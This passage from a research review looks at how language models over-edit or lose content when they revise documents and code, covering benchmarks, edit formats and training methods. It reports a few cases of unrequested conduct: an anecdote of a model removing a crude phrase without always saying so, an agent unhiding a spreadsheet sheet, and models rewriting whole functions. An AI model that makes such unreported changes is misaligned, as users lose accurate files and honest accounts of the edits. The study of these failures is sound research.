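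Deletion caused 70% to 73% of the loss for the weakest models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. If these shares hold for the overall scores, GPT-4o lost about 60 points to deletion and 25 to corruption, while Opus lost about 7 and 20. These figures are rough, because the breakdown covers only 38 of the 52 kinds of document, and GPT-4o had much less text left to corrupt. Still, corruption probably dominates in the stronger models mainly because they delete far less.

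Counting elements also misses some omissions. If a model drops *unless the pan is non-stick* from a recipe step, the number of steps stays the same, so the loss counts as corruption. The same happens if it deletes one entry and invents another. When the researchers labelled individual failures instead, deletion made up 28% of Opus's failures and 43% of GPT-4o's, a much smaller difference than counting elements gave.

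Corruption is often harder for a reader to spot than omission, because altering amounts doesn't make a document look short the way losing a third of its entries does.

### Longer documents lose a larger share

Laban and colleagues also gave GPT-5.4 shorter and longer versions of the same documents. After 20 edits, it scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens, 79.0 at 4,000 and 59.9 at 10,000. After two edits, the differences were much smaller, with scores of 97.3, 94.1 and 90.1.

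The percentage of content lost rose from about 9% to 40% when documents were roughly ten times as long, so each passage was more likely to be lost in a longer document. The test covered only five kinds of document, all built from lists of entries, such as calendars and playlists, so prose may behave differently.

Including related files that the edits didn't require also lowered performance. In the main experiment, GPT-5.4's final score rose from 71.5 to 77.8 when the researchers removed them.

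In grammar correction, by contrast, Karpo and Chernodub found that models left more sentences untouched when they received many at once. Their models could copy most sentences in order, whereas edits in DELEGATE-52 often require taking a document apart and putting it back together. GPT-5.2 scored slightly lower on edits that involved splitting and merging than on local changes to text.

### How much of the loss is over-editing

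DELEGATE-52's score falls both when a model makes unrequested changes and when it fails to do what was requested. For example, a model converting a set of accounts to euros and back might get the arithmetic wrong, which is a failure at the requested change, and also drop a payee's name, which is an unrequested change. GPT-5.4's loss of 28.5% is therefore not a rate of over-editing.

A partly completed edit can also raise the score, because it leaves less to reverse. When the researchers had GPT-5.4 check a sample of individual edits, it found that about one in six carried out only part of the instruction. The benchmark also excludes requests such as *improve the writing style*, because there is no exact way to undo them. These requests gave models the most freedom to change essays and stories.

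Microsoft, where the researchers work, later described the benchmark as a stress test in *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. The company added that the research did not measure whether models completed their tasks or whether users were satisfied.

### Whether tools prevent the damage

A model with the right tools can change one line of a file without regenerating the rest. Laban and colleagues tested four models with and without a basic harness, the software that connects a model to files and tools, and all four did worse with it. The harness let the models read, write and delete files and run Python code.

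| Model | Score after 20 edits, no tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.5 | 68.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.1 | 63.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.5 | 52.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5 | 40.4 |

The models with tools had an advantage because they could choose not to open irrelevant files. But the harness had no dedicated command for replacing a single passage. In the Hacker News thread *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, the software developer Simon Willison argued that reading a file and writing it back is "just round-tripping with an extra step". The models could have written Python code to make a small replacement, but GPT-5.4 relied on code alone for only 45% of its edits, and GPT-4.1 for 10%.

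Others in the Hacker News thread disagreed. A developer of coding tools doubted that search-and-replace commands are more accurate than a full rewrite, and another commenter suggested their main advantage is speed and cost. One user described a clear, though anecdotal, case of over-editing in which a model kept removing a crude phrase from a project's introductory file while making other edits to it, sometimes without reporting the change.

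Evidence from another benchmark supports Willison's broader point that results depend heavily on the harness. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *DocOps*, tested agents on 210 tasks with Excel, Word, PowerPoint and PDF files. For each task, a program checked whether the agent had made the requested change and preserved specified material outside its scope, such as other worksheets. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed:

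- 13.8% of tasks with a fixed set of document commands
- 52.4% with a command line
- 67.1% with OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, and written guidance for each type of file.

The model and the tasks were the same each time, so poor results with one basic harness don't show that tools are generally unhelpful. Microsoft also cautions in its statement that the harness in DELEGATE-52 doesn't represent systems built for specific kinds of work.

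Even with good tools, longer tasks remained difficult. Averaged over the harnesses, GPT-5.5 passed 72.5% of tasks with a single edit but only 23.7% of those that drew on several documents. These rates don't distinguish incomplete work from damage to the rest of the file. In one common failure, the agent put a fixed number in a spreadsheet cell that should have contained a formula. Such a cell can look correct until someone changes the data the formula would have used.

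### What later models leave unchanged

In September 2026, Wu and Wu compared three agents on 170 tasks with office files. One agent was Codex with a newer model, which their records label gpt-6-sol. Their checks on simple, local edits come closer to measuring over-editing than DELEGATE-52 does, because they test the requested change and the rest of the file separately.

Codex made the requested change in all 50 easy tasks, but in eight of the 20 spreadsheets it also made a hidden worksheet visible. Because the unrequested change was the same every time, it may come from how the agent saves spreadsheets rather than from eight separate decisions by the model. It could still matter to someone who unknowingly sends a client the file with that sheet visible.

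None of the three agents passed any of the 50 hard tasks, each of which required consistent changes to a spreadsheet, a presentation and a document. Codex returned a full set of valid files for 49 tasks, but in all 49 the document failed the check for changes to text that should have stayed the same. That check can reject acceptable alternatives, though, and it doesn't measure how serious a change was. Nobody independently reviewed its verdicts. Codex also didn't complete all the required updates in any of the 50 tasks, so damage to other material was not the only reason it failed.

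People also do badly on all-or-nothing tests. Ding, Park and colleagues (2026), in *WordInferBench*, asked nine people and six coding agents to change the formatting of real Word documents. When the instructions spelled out every change, the people completed 50.0% of the tasks without a mistake, while Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code completed 62.9%. But the people got slightly more of the individual settings right, 85.1% against 82.3%. DELEGATE-52 has no human baseline, so it can't show how a careful person would do after 20 edits.

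### When other passages have to change

A model can also damage a long document by changing too little. If an author corrects a figure's caption, a paragraph ten pages later may still describe the figure the old way and need correcting too.

Wang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *LEDGER*, tried to find such passages with a map of the document. LEDGER works in four steps:

1. It divides the document into units, such as sections, paragraphs and figures.
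2. It links two units if one refers to the other, depends on it or contains it, or if they cover similar topics.
3. For each request, it follows the links from the target and gives the model only the most closely connected units, typically 10% to 15% of the document.
4. After the edit, it checks for broken references, inconsistent terms and passages that no longer fit together.

For example, if the user changes a theorem in section 3, LEDGER can retrieve the proof in section 7, even if the two passages share few words.

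The researchers compared LEDGER with a method that gave the model the whole document but changed only the target section. Across six models, LEDGER raised the average score for consistent structure and references from 57% to 76%. The comparison may favour LEDGER, since a method that edits only one section can't repair the others. The size of the test is unclear, because the paper reports 1,900 cases but the six types it lists add up to 880. None of the paper's main measures shows how much unrelated text stayed unchanged.

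Models can also miss necessary changes in scientific manuscripts. In *EditPropBench* (2026), even the best system missed about 30% of the harder updates that a changed fact required. Telling a model to edit only one paragraph can prevent over-editing but leave that paragraph contradicting the rest of the document.

### Finding what has gone missing

An ordinary comparison program can find every deletion if the model has left the rest of the text unchanged. But if the model has reworded most paragraphs, even harmlessly, the program marks most of the document as changed, and a missing condition is hard to find among hundreds of marks.

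Another option is to give both versions to a language model and ask what is missing. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tests this task with material such as poems with some lines removed. *No More Free Lunch* (2026) includes a similar test that removes three sentences from a 90-sentence passage of travel writing. Large continuous gaps are easy for models to find, but scattered single sentences, such as one lost from a contract, are hard.

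Asking a model for an overall rating is unreliable too. Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate how closely an edited document matched the original in meaning. When the edited document and the original were similar in length, its ratings correlated at only 0.47 with the benchmark's scores. It tended to rate damaged documents too highly because they looked much like the originals.

Models are much better at noticing additions than omissions. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), three versions of Qwen2.5, an older open-weight model, reviewed lists of answers after researchers had added wrong items or removed right ones. The two smaller versions caught 71% and 86% of the additions but only 10% and 15% of the omissions. The largest caught 38% of the omissions, but it also suggested more than five unsupported items for each list that was already correct.

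*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) gives an explanation for this gap: a reviewer can question only the items it can name. It can check an added claim by reading the page, but it needs another source to know that a claim is missing. When a model edits an existing document, the original can supply the list of items to look for.

*One note in three* (2026) describes this kind of check for clinical notes that AI systems write from recorded consultations. The checker lists the facts in the transcript and looks for each one in the note. One version caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. Another, which used a single automatically optimised prompt, caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%.

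Suppose 200 of 1,000 notes lack an important fact. At those rates, the first version would flag about 49 of the incomplete notes and 22 of the complete ones, while the second would flag about 74 and 50. Even the second would miss about 126 incomplete notes. Both versions also miss an omission if the same content appears elsewhere in the note. For example, a model could drop a warning from a patient's instructions, and neither version would flag it if the history section still mentioned the warning.

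## Edit formats that limit what can change

A model can output only its edits instead of generating the whole corrected text, and an ordinary program can apply them to the original and copy everything else. Giving a model file tools doesn't guarantee that it will work this way, and the models in DELEGATE-52 did worse with a basic set of tools. A suitable edit format prevents unintended changes outside the edits, but the model can still make too many edits.

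### One sentence in four formats

The learner's sentence *My brother have many friend at school* needs two changes, *has* and *friends*. The table shows how a model could express them in four kinds of format, the last in two versions.

| Format | What the model outputs |
|---|---|
| A tag for each word | keep, keep, third-person singular, keep, plural, keep, keep |
| Deletion and insertion | Delete *have* and *friend*, put a blank in each gap, fill the blanks with *has* and *friends* |
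| Spans with replacements | *2 3 has, 4 5 friends* |
| Commands: search and replace | Find *have many friend* and replace it with *has many friends* |
| Commands: copy and write | Copy lines 1 to 4, write a new line 5, copy lines 6 to 20 |

LaserTagger, described in *Encode, Tag, Realize* (Malmi, Krause and colleagues, 2019), tags each word as keep or delete and can add a phrase in front of it. To change *have* to *has*, it deletes *have* and adds *has*. It can add only the 500 phrases that were added most often in the training data. The grammar corrector in *GECToR* (Omelianchuk, Atrasevych and colleagues, 2020) has 5,000 tags. Most insert or substitute one particular word, but 29 describe a type of change, such as making a noun plural.

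GECToR gives each word only one tag per pass, so it runs over the same sentence several times. In *A ten years old boy go school*, the first pass changes *go* to *goes* and the second adds *to*.

The Levenshtein Transformer (Gu, Wang and Zhao, 2019) also works in rounds. In each round it deletes words, inserts blanks between the remaining words and fills them. It normally stops when there is nothing left to delete or insert. FELIX (Mallinson, Severyn and colleagues, 2020) takes only two steps. A tagger chooses which words to keep and links each one to the word that should follow it, so it can move words. A second model then fills the blanks.

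Kaneko and Okazaki (2023), in *Reducing Sequence Length by Predicting Edit Spans with Large Language Models*, trained ordinary language models to output the position of each edit and the replacement text. They number the gaps between words, starting with 0 before the first word. If the third word is *have*, it lies between gaps 2 and 3, so the output *2 3 has* changes it to *has*. For an insertion, the model outputs the same number twice, followed by the new text. For a deletion, it outputs the two numbers with no new text, and for a sentence without errors, it outputs *None*.

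Coding tools such as Aider use search and replace, in which the model quotes a passage and supplies the new version. *Copy-as-Decode* (Liu, 2026) proposes a format with two commands, one to copy a range of lines from the original and one to write new text. *Causal Edit Serialization* (CES; Robinson, 2026) has commands to insert, delete, replace, copy and move. A CES model picks each position by scoring the positions in the original, so it doesn't have to write position numbers.

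### What the program guarantees

With tags, spans or search and replace, the program leaves everything outside the named passages unchanged. If those passages cover K of a text's N words, at least N − K of the original words stay the same. The two span edits in the table cover two of the seven words, so *My*, *brother*, *many*, *at* and *school* can't change.

The guarantee is weaker when the format makes the model repeat correct words along with its corrections. The search-and-replace edit in the table includes *many*, which the model has to write again and could change to *numerous*. Searching for *have* alone would avoid this, but *have* probably occurs elsewhere in the document. A longer search string is easier to locate, but it contains more correct words that the model could change.

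Copy-as-Decode works with whole lines, so correcting one word means rewriting the line it is on. If a file stores each paragraph as a single line, correcting one comma means rewriting the whole paragraph, which risks unrequested changes anywhere in it. Liu calculated how much of the final text a perfect set of commands could copy in 154 document edits and 328 code fixes, and found 98% for the documents, 79% for JavaScript and 74% for Python. Copying individual tokens instead of lines would raise these figures to between 91% and 99%.

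Copy commands also drop any text the model doesn't mention, whereas span edits leave it in place. If the model copies lines 1 to 4, writes a new line 5 and then copies lines 7 to 20, line 6 is missing from the result. The copied lines are exact, but the format doesn't guarantee that the model copies every line it should.

The Levenshtein Transformer protects text only within a round. A word that it keeps in the first round may be deleted in the second.

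### What the format leaves open

None of these formats limits the number or length of the passages a model changes, or prevents unnecessary changes. In Kaneko and Okazaki's format, *3 4 numerous* is a valid edit, and so is *0 7* followed by an entirely new sentence. A model can also reverse a finding by inserting *not*, without changing any of the original words.

A tagger still labels each word to be kept or changed, so even a small chance of a wrong change per word adds up over a paragraph, as it does when a model regenerates the text.

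Small edits can also reverse the meaning of a sentence. Malmi and colleagues give an example in which *postal service was in no way responsible* became *postal service was responsible*. A tagger can make this change by deleting three words. They found misleading changes of this kind in the output of both LaserTagger and a model that regenerated the text.

How much a tagger edits depends heavily on its settings. Omelianchuk and colleagues made GECToR more cautious without changing its set of tags. They raised the probability of the keep tag and required a minimum estimated probability of error before the model made changes. On CoNLL-2014, precision rose from 66.7% to 77.5% and recall fell from 49.9% to 40.2%. For every 100 reference corrections, the number of edits that matched a reference fell from about 50 to 40, and the number that did not match fell from about 25 to 12.

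Mallinson and colleagues' results for text simplification also suggest that the format doesn't determine how much a system edits. Edit-based systems left 8% to 21% of sentences unchanged, while four neural systems that regenerated the text left 6% to 27% unchanged.

Robinson compared formats more directly by training small language models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters, to use each one. After fine-tuning on grammar corrections, the largest models had these results on 485 sentences:

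| Format | Sentences changed | Moved closer to the reference | Moved farther away |
|---|---|---|---|
| CES commands | 90.0% | 5.4% | 68.5% |
| Whole text | 72.9% | 15.3% | 53.9% |
| Rounds of deletion and insertion | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

CES preserved everything outside its edits, yet it moved more sentences away from the reference than regeneration did. The model that worked in rounds hardly edited at all. All of these models corrected poorly, and scoring against a single reference penalises some good edits, so the ranking may not hold for larger models. Still, the results show that a model using an edit format can edit too much or too little.

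Wrong edit positions were only part of the problem. When Robinson gave one CES model the correct positions and types of edit and left it to supply the wording, it still moved 74% of sentences farther from the reference.

Further training made CES much more selective. It changed about 23% of 5,000 other sentences, and GPT-5 Mini judged 619 of the edited sentences better than the originals and 382 worse. It changed 3.5% of sentences that people had already corrected.

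Robinson then tried a stricter version that accepted an edit only if it altered at most four characters in one place and the model was confident enough. With this rule, 601 sentences improved and 138 got worse, and the share of already corrected sentences that changed fell to 1.5%. The edit format was the same, so the limits on size and number came from the added rule. But the stricter version did not change 82% of the faulty sentences, and no human judges checked the results.

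### What the formats cost

A fixed list of tags can't express every correction. LaserTagger's 500 phrases could reproduce only 40% of the corrected sentences in its grammar training data, so it had to be trained on those alone. GECToR's 5,000 tags cover 98% of the errors in CoNLL-2014, but rare words remain difficult. *An Extended Sequence Tagging Vocabulary for Grammatical Error Correction* (2023) explains that GECToR can correct a misspelled word only if the right spelling is on its list, and adds a tag that marks a word as misspelled so that a spelling program can correct it.

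A short list limits over-editing in one way, because the system can't insert a synonym that isn't on it. But it also blocks rare corrections, even when the text needs them.

Formats that use positions work only if the positions are exact. If a model outputs *3 4 has* instead of *2 3 has*, the program replaces *many* and leaves *have* in place. Liu took correct copy commands and randomly shifted the start and end of each range by up to one line. The share of 482 texts that came out exactly right fell from 100% to 15%.

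Search and replace avoids numbers, but it failed in 11 of 97 cases even when the edits were correct. Each time, the quoted passage occurred more than once and the program changed the wrong occurrence.

In 2023, Kaneko and Okazaki found that GPT-3 and ChatGPT couldn't produce correct positions without special training. Liu trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on up to 385 examples, and it got only 12% to 17% of the test cases exactly right. Most of its failures involved errors at both the start and the end of a copied range. Stronger models do better. GPT-5 mini reached 80% when Liu prompted it, without training, to use line-copying commands.

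Many of these formats handle moving words awkwardly. To turn *John and Mary* into *Mary and John*, a system that can't move words has to delete some and write them again, so the program no longer guarantees that they stay unchanged. Post-editing translations into German often requires such moves. When Mallinson and colleagues removed FELIX's ability to reorder, the share of words it had to fill in rose from 17% to 42%.

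The next table shows translation edit rate (TER), where lower is better, for English–German post-editing. It combines results from Mallinson and colleagues and from Gu and colleagues, who used the same WMT data.

| System | TER |
|---|---|
| Draft left unchanged | 24.5 |
| Transformer that regenerates the text | 22.1 |
| LaserTagger | 24.3 |
| FELIX | 21.9 |
| FELIX without reordering | 29.1 |
| Levenshtein Transformer, trained only to translate | 28.7 |
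| Levenshtein Transformer, trained only to post-edit | 21.9 |
| Levenshtein Transformer, trained to translate, then to post-edit | 19.2 |

Two of the edit-based systems did worse than leaving the draft alone, while the regenerating Transformer did about as well as FELIX. Training made a larger difference than the format. The Levenshtein Transformer trained only to translate raised TER by about 4 points, but further training on human post-edits lowered it to 19.2. Gu and colleagues note that human translators normally fix only a few errors in a draft, which a model trained only to translate has had no chance to learn.

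### How much faster edits are

The benefit of these formats is clearer for speed, which was one of the main reasons for developing them. On grammar correction, Kaneko and Okazaki's span outputs were about a fifth as long as the full text. The fastest version of LaserTagger took 13 milliseconds per input, compared with 1,773 for a model that regenerates the text, although a slower version (535 milliseconds) was more accurate.

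Some of the larger reported speed-ups depend on comparison with a slow baseline. GECToR was about ten times as fast as a Transformer that tracked 12 candidate outputs at once, but less than twice as fast as one that tracked a single output. Gu and colleagues report a speed-up of up to five times.

Copy-as-Decode saves time because the model can process a copied passage all at once instead of generating it token by token. Liu calculates that this could make editing up to 13 times as fast across the three sets of texts. That figure assumes perfect commands, and nobody has yet measured the speedup in a complete system. In Robinson's timing test, CES took a median of 308 milliseconds per edit and regeneration took 438, but the quality of the edits differed.

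### Why regenerating models can edit too little

A model that regenerates the whole text can change any word. But if developers fine-tune it on texts that need few corrections, it may learn to copy its input, errors included.

Kaneko and Okazaki give the example *Since we do not to bring cash to pay for the transportation fee*, where the correction inserts *need* after *not*. The full corrected sentence has 23 words and punctuation marks, and 22 of them come from the original. A model that always predicts the next word of the original is therefore right nearly every time during training. Many training sentences need no change, including most of those in NUCLE, the corpus Kaneko and Okazaki used for grammar correction.

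Kaneko and Okazaki's LLaMA model that regenerated the text left the error in this sentence, while the version trained to output spans corrected it with *4 4 need*. But this is a single example, and the overall difference was small. On CoNLL-2014, three of the four models scored 0.5 to 0.9 points higher with spans, and the fourth scored 0.6 points lower. The paper doesn't report precision and recall separately, so these results can't show whether the span models made more edits.

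A model trained to output spans can also learn the easy habit of answering *None*. One model in Robinson's comparison changed only 0.7% of sentences, which shows that edit formats don't prevent under-editing either.

The Sinhala translation study by Wijesiri and colleagues provides stronger evidence of copying because Gemma 3 1B left most of the faulty segments unchanged even after training on human corrections.

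Models that regenerate the text can also be precise. The table compares systems on the BEA-2019 test, using the measure of unmatched edits from the discussion of grammar correction. The Gemini figures come from Karpo and Chernodub's tuned prompt, with recall calculated from their reported precision and F0.5.

| System | Output | Precision | Recall | Unmatched edits per 100 reference corrections |
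|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regenerating model trained on about 4,000 sentences | Whole text | 6.1% | 14.1% | 217 |
| LaserTagger, trained on the same sentences | Tags | 47.5% | 25.6% | 28 |
| 2019 competition entry, trained on over 100 million examples | Whole text | 70.2% | 48.0% | 20 |
| GECToR | Tags | 79.2% | 53.9% | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, tuned prompt | Whole text | 82.3% | about 66% | 14 |

With little training data, the tagging model LaserTagger made about an eighth as many unmatched edits as the regenerating model and found more of the errors. With far more data, however, a regenerating system had higher precision and recall than LaserTagger. Gemini made about as few unmatched edits as GECToR, another tagging model, and corrected more errors.

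With a plain prompt, the same Gemini model made more than four times as many unmatched edits. It regenerated the sentences both times, so regeneration alone can't explain the difference.

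## Selecting and training for smaller edits

An edit format can protect the text outside the edits, but it doesn't limit how many edits a model makes. Researchers have tried to reduce that number by filtering a model's edits afterward or by training the model to make fewer.

### Voting on edits

The edit voting that Goto and colleagues tested needs no training. The model corrects the same sentence eight times, picking each token at random according to its probability so that the corrections differ. A program then applies only the edits that appear in at least a threshold number of those corrections.

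The method assumes that needed edits recur more often than needless ones. Grammar allows few ways to repair *my brother have*, but there are many ways to polish a sentence that is already correct. Suppose a model corrects *My brother have many friend at school* eight times and makes these edits:

| Edit | Found in corrections | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| *have* → *has* | 1 to 8 | 8 |
| *friend* → *friends* | 1 to 7 | 7 |
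| Insert *his* before *school* | 5 to 8 | 4 |
| *many* → *numerous* | 1 to 3 | 3 |
| *many* → *several* | 4 and 5 | 2 |

A threshold of 5, 6 or 7 produces *My brother has many friends at school*, even though each of the eight corrections contains a needless edit. A threshold of 4 lets *his* through, and a threshold of 8 leaves *friend* uncorrected.

Minimum Bayes risk decoding, which Goto and colleagues used for comparison, picks the single correction that agrees best with the others. In this example, it would have to pick a correction with a needless edit.

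Voting works less well when an error has several good repairs. If five corrections of *I often look at TV* use *watch TV* and three use *see TV*, neither edit reaches a threshold of six votes, and the error stays in the text even though the model repaired it every time.

### What the vote removes

Goto and colleagues chose the threshold for each dataset by trying every value on practice data. The table compares the vote with ordinary output, in which the model always picks the most probable token. The English results are from Google's Gemma 2 9B, and the others are from Gemma 3 12B.

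| Dataset | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | Unmatched edits per 100 reference corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English web text (CWEB-G) | 29.4 → 40.8 | 63.9 → 52.1 | 33.0 → 42.7 | 153 → 76 |
| English essays (BEA-2019) | 58.4 → 65.0 | 64.4 → 60.3 | 59.5 → 64.0 | 46 → 32 |
| Czech | 68.7 → 78.4 | 67.5 → 58.2 | 68.5 → 73.3 | 31 → 16 |
| Ukrainian | 40.8 → 50.4 | 38.4 → 26.0 | 40.3 → 42.5 | 56 → 26 |
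| Korean | 40.8 → 50.9 | 23.6 → 19.3 | 35.6 → 38.3 | 34 → 19 |
| German | 57.2 → 57.6 | 53.9 → 39.6 | 56.5 → 52.8 | 40 → 29 |

The trade-off was best on the English web text, where the vote removed more than six unmatched edits for every correct one. In German, the vote removed more correct edits than unmatched ones, and F0.5 fell for all three models tested. Gemma's GLEU score rose from 63.1 to 70.2 in Hindi but fell from 87.1 to 86.4 in Romanian.

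Goto and colleagues attribute these differences mainly to how many corrections the texts need. The Hindi and Ukrainian sentences need about one changed word each, and the German ones nearly three. But the Czech sentences need more than two and still improved, so the number of corrections doesn't fully explain the differences.

Part of the benefit comes from fixing a problem largely separate from over-editing. Llama-3.1-8B sometimes corrected a sentence and then continued with unrelated text, which the vote removes because it rarely recurs word for word. This probably explains much of Llama's rise in GLEU on *JFLEG*, from 36.2 to 58.5, since fluency edits are acceptable in that corpus. Gemma 2 9B's score there hardly changed (62.6 to 62.8).

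The vote also can't remove a needless edit that the model makes every time. On CWEB-G, the best threshold for Gemma was 8, so every remaining edit had appeared in all eight corrections. Even so, 59% of these edits matched no reference. Some may be good edits that the annotators didn't make, but others are probably needless changes that the model makes consistently. In one of Goto and colleagues' examples, Llama changed *travelling* to the American *traveling*, an edit that remained at a threshold of 4 and disappeared only at 7.

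The method requires eight outputs per sentence, and using more brought little improvement. It also needs corrected practice texts for choosing the threshold, but it makes the wording of the prompt matter a little less. Across ten prompts, Gemma 2 9B's average F0.5 on practice sentences from BEA-2019 rose from 43.9 to 50.7, and the standard deviation fell from 2.6 to 1.2.

### Training on sentences that are already correct

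Developers of older neural correctors often removed error-free sentences from the training data because those systems missed too many errors. Staruch and colleagues suspected that language models need more of these sentences. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on two sets of learner sentences, about 63,000 in total, with different shares of error-free examples. They created more error-free examples by using each corrected sentence as both the input and the answer. For example, the pair *Alice have a cat* → *Alice has a cat* also yields *Alice has a cat* → *Alice has a cat*.

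| Training data | Sentences with errors | Precision | Recall | Unmatched edits per 100 reference corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only sentences with errors | 100% | 60.7 | 58.8 | 38 |
| Original mix | 65–69% | 69.0 | 57.1 | 26 |
| Original mix plus corrected copies | 40–41% | 71.4 | 53.4 | 21 |

Keeping the original error-free sentences removed 12 unmatched edits and fewer than 2 correct ones. Adding the copies removed about 4 more unmatched edits but also about 4 correct ones.

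Their second method changes the order of training. In the final stage, the model first sees only sentences with errors and then only correct sentences, at a much lower learning rate. The learning rate controls how far each example shifts the model. During the last step the right answer is always an exact copy, so the model learns only to leave text alone. If the rate is too high, it stops correcting:

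| Learning rate in the last step | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 65.9 | 58.2 | 64.2 |
| 0.0000003 | 73.6 | 48.7 | 66.8 |
| 0.0000005 | 79.7 | 24.8 | 55.3 |

Staruch and colleagues acknowledge that the rate needs careful tuning for each new model or dataset. At its best setting, and with copies included in the first dataset, the schedule scored 77.4 on the BEA-2019 test, compared with 74.1 for the copies alone. On CoNLL-2014 the two methods scored about the same (69.2 and 69.4). The researchers tuned the rate on BEA-2019 practice sentences, so some of the schedule's advantage may come from a better fit to that test.

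### Giving some edits or words more weight

Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of responses, making the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. A single correction can contain both a good repair and a needless synonym, so judging the whole sentence doesn't show which edit was at fault. In 2025, Liang and colleagues introduced edit-wise preference optimisation (EPO), which applies rewards to individual edits. According to Staruch and colleagues, a model with 7 billion parameters trained this way scored 75.9 on the BEA-2019 benchmark and 70.3 on CoNLL-2014.

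Goto and colleagues also tried voting on the output of an EPO model and found little improvement. They conclude that the training had already dealt with overcorrection. But before the vote, the model still made about 63 unmatched edits per 100 reference corrections on CWEB-G. It may make these edits too consistently for a vote to remove them.

Other researchers give some words more weight in ordinary fine-tuning. Training normally minimises a loss, which is high when the model gives the right next word a low probability. In an edited text, most of those words are copies. Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *HyperEdit*, therefore add a second loss that covers only the changed words:

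Total loss = average loss over all words + average loss over changed words

In a 100-word text with two changed words, each changed word has a weight of 1/100 + 1/2 = 0.51, while each copied word has a weight of 0.01. This weighting trains the model much more strongly to get the requested change right. It is less clear why it would prevent other changes, because copying now counts for relatively less.

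Zeng and colleagues describe the added loss as a way to prevent over-editing, but they don't report how often the model makes unrequested changes. Their main score, Diff-BLEU, compares the wording of the model's edits with the reference edits. Needless edits can lower it, but so can missed or badly worded ones. Adding the loss raised the overall score from 0.145 to 0.157 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the improvement came from documents in LaTeX, a typesetting language, but the score for code fell slightly.

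Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *PAFT*, did the reverse in program repair by giving double weight to code that should stay the same. With otherwise identical training, this raised the share of bugs that one model fixed on the first attempt from 8.3% to 10.1% and cut the average edit distance of its working repairs from 111 to 81 characters. Quadruple weight removed most of the benefit. PAFT and HyperEdit used different tasks and measures, so their results don't show which emphasis works better for prose.

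### Penalties for losing meaning

Parkar, Marimuthu and colleagues (2026), in *RLDE*, trained a small model to improve documents through separate edits. For each sentence it can insert, delete or replace up to five words, or do nothing. Reinforcement learning rewards an edit if the paragraph improves:

Reward = 0.40 × readability gain + 0.35 × predictability gain + 0.25 × grammar gain − 2.0 × meaning penalty − 1.5 × length penalty

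The predictability gain measures how much easier GPT-2 finds it to predict the text. The penalties apply only below fixed limits:

- Meaning penalty = 0.85 − similarity between the paragraph before and after the edit, if the similarity is below 0.85
- Length penalty = 0.80 − new length / old length, if less than 80% of the length remains

Without the meaning penalty, the model learned to delete text because shorter passages scored as more readable. Its output was 55% as long as the original, compared with 97% under the full reward.

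However, these penalties don't discourage small needless edits. Replacing *many* with *numerous* would hardly change the similarity, so the penalty would be zero. Any edit that makes a correct sentence more readable or predictable can also earn a reward. The system has a limit of five edits per paragraph, which may restrain it more than the penalties do.

Three annotators judged the results on 200 paragraphs. They counted an edit as unnecessary if it made the sentence worse, changed the author's meaning or brought no clear benefit. By this standard, 12.4% of RLDE's edits were unnecessary, compared with 18.5% for the tagging system GECToR and 22.1% for GPT-4.

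The comparison with GPT-4 is weak evidence about current models, because Parkar and colleagues used a version from June 2023. They also asked it to improve clarity and readability as well as grammar, which permitted extensive rewording. The rate of unnecessary edits is a share of the edits made, so it doesn't measure how many a reader would find on a page. GPT-4 also corrected more of the errors, with a success rate of 62.1% against 56.2%.

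### Code with a known minimal repair

All of these results depend on references or human judgement to decide which edits were needed. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, researchers at the National University of Singapore largely avoided this problem by creating the errors themselves. They inserted one or two small bugs, such as changing `<` to `<=`, into each of 400 short, working Python functions and checked that the altered function failed its tests. Undoing these changes is a known minimal repair, and in half of the functions it changes only one token. This makes the study the cleanest controlled test of over-editing discussed here.

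The main measure is excess edit distance:

Excess = d(model's repair, buggy code) − d(minimal repair, buggy code)

Here d is the edit distance in tokens divided by the length of the longer version, ignoring comments and formatting. If one token in a 100-token function is wrong, the minimal repair has a distance of 0.01. A model that replaces 20 tokens has a distance of 0.20, so its excess is 0.19. The researchers usually calculated the excess only for repairs that passed the tests, because otherwise a model could score well by leaving the code unchanged.

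To check the measure, three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of working repairs. In about 95% of the cases with a clear majority, they found the repair with the lower excess easier to review. In a separate check of 100 repairs with a high excess, an annotator found unnecessary edits in 79 and a valid alternative fix in 17, and was unsure about 4. So a repair can differ a lot from the minimal one without being over-edited.

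When models were simply asked to fix the function, the average excess across 50 combinations of model and settings was 0.195. In one case, the minimal repair changed one line, while GPT-5.4 deleted five and inserted 60, and both versions passed the same tests. Among 530 working repairs with an excess of at least 0.5, 64% added broad checks or fallbacks, and 63% solved the task from scratch instead of fixing the existing code.

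The researchers then added "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to the request. The excess fell in all 50 combinations, to an average of 0.131, and the share of functions that passed their tests rose from 81.5% to 83.7%. Stricter wording can reduce the excess further. For Qwen3-14B, this instruction lowered the excess from 0.123 to 0.074, while a limit of three changed lines lowered it to 0.024 with about the same success rate.

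In English grammar correction, a short minimal-edit instruction made every model miss more errors. One likely reason this differs from the code results is that each function had a definite bug that made a test fail. A grammar corrector also has to decide about doubtful cases, and a model trying to make few changes may leave those alone.

### Comparing ways to train for small repairs

The same researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on 4,141 programs with inserted bugs. They compared four methods:

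- **Supervised fine-tuning:** the model learns to reproduce the minimal repair.
- **Filtered fine-tuning:** the model produces eight repairs per program and learns from the three smallest that work.
- **Direct preference optimisation (DPO):** the model learns to prefer its smallest working repair to its largest.
- **Reinforcement learning:** the model tries 16 repairs per program and receives a reward for each.

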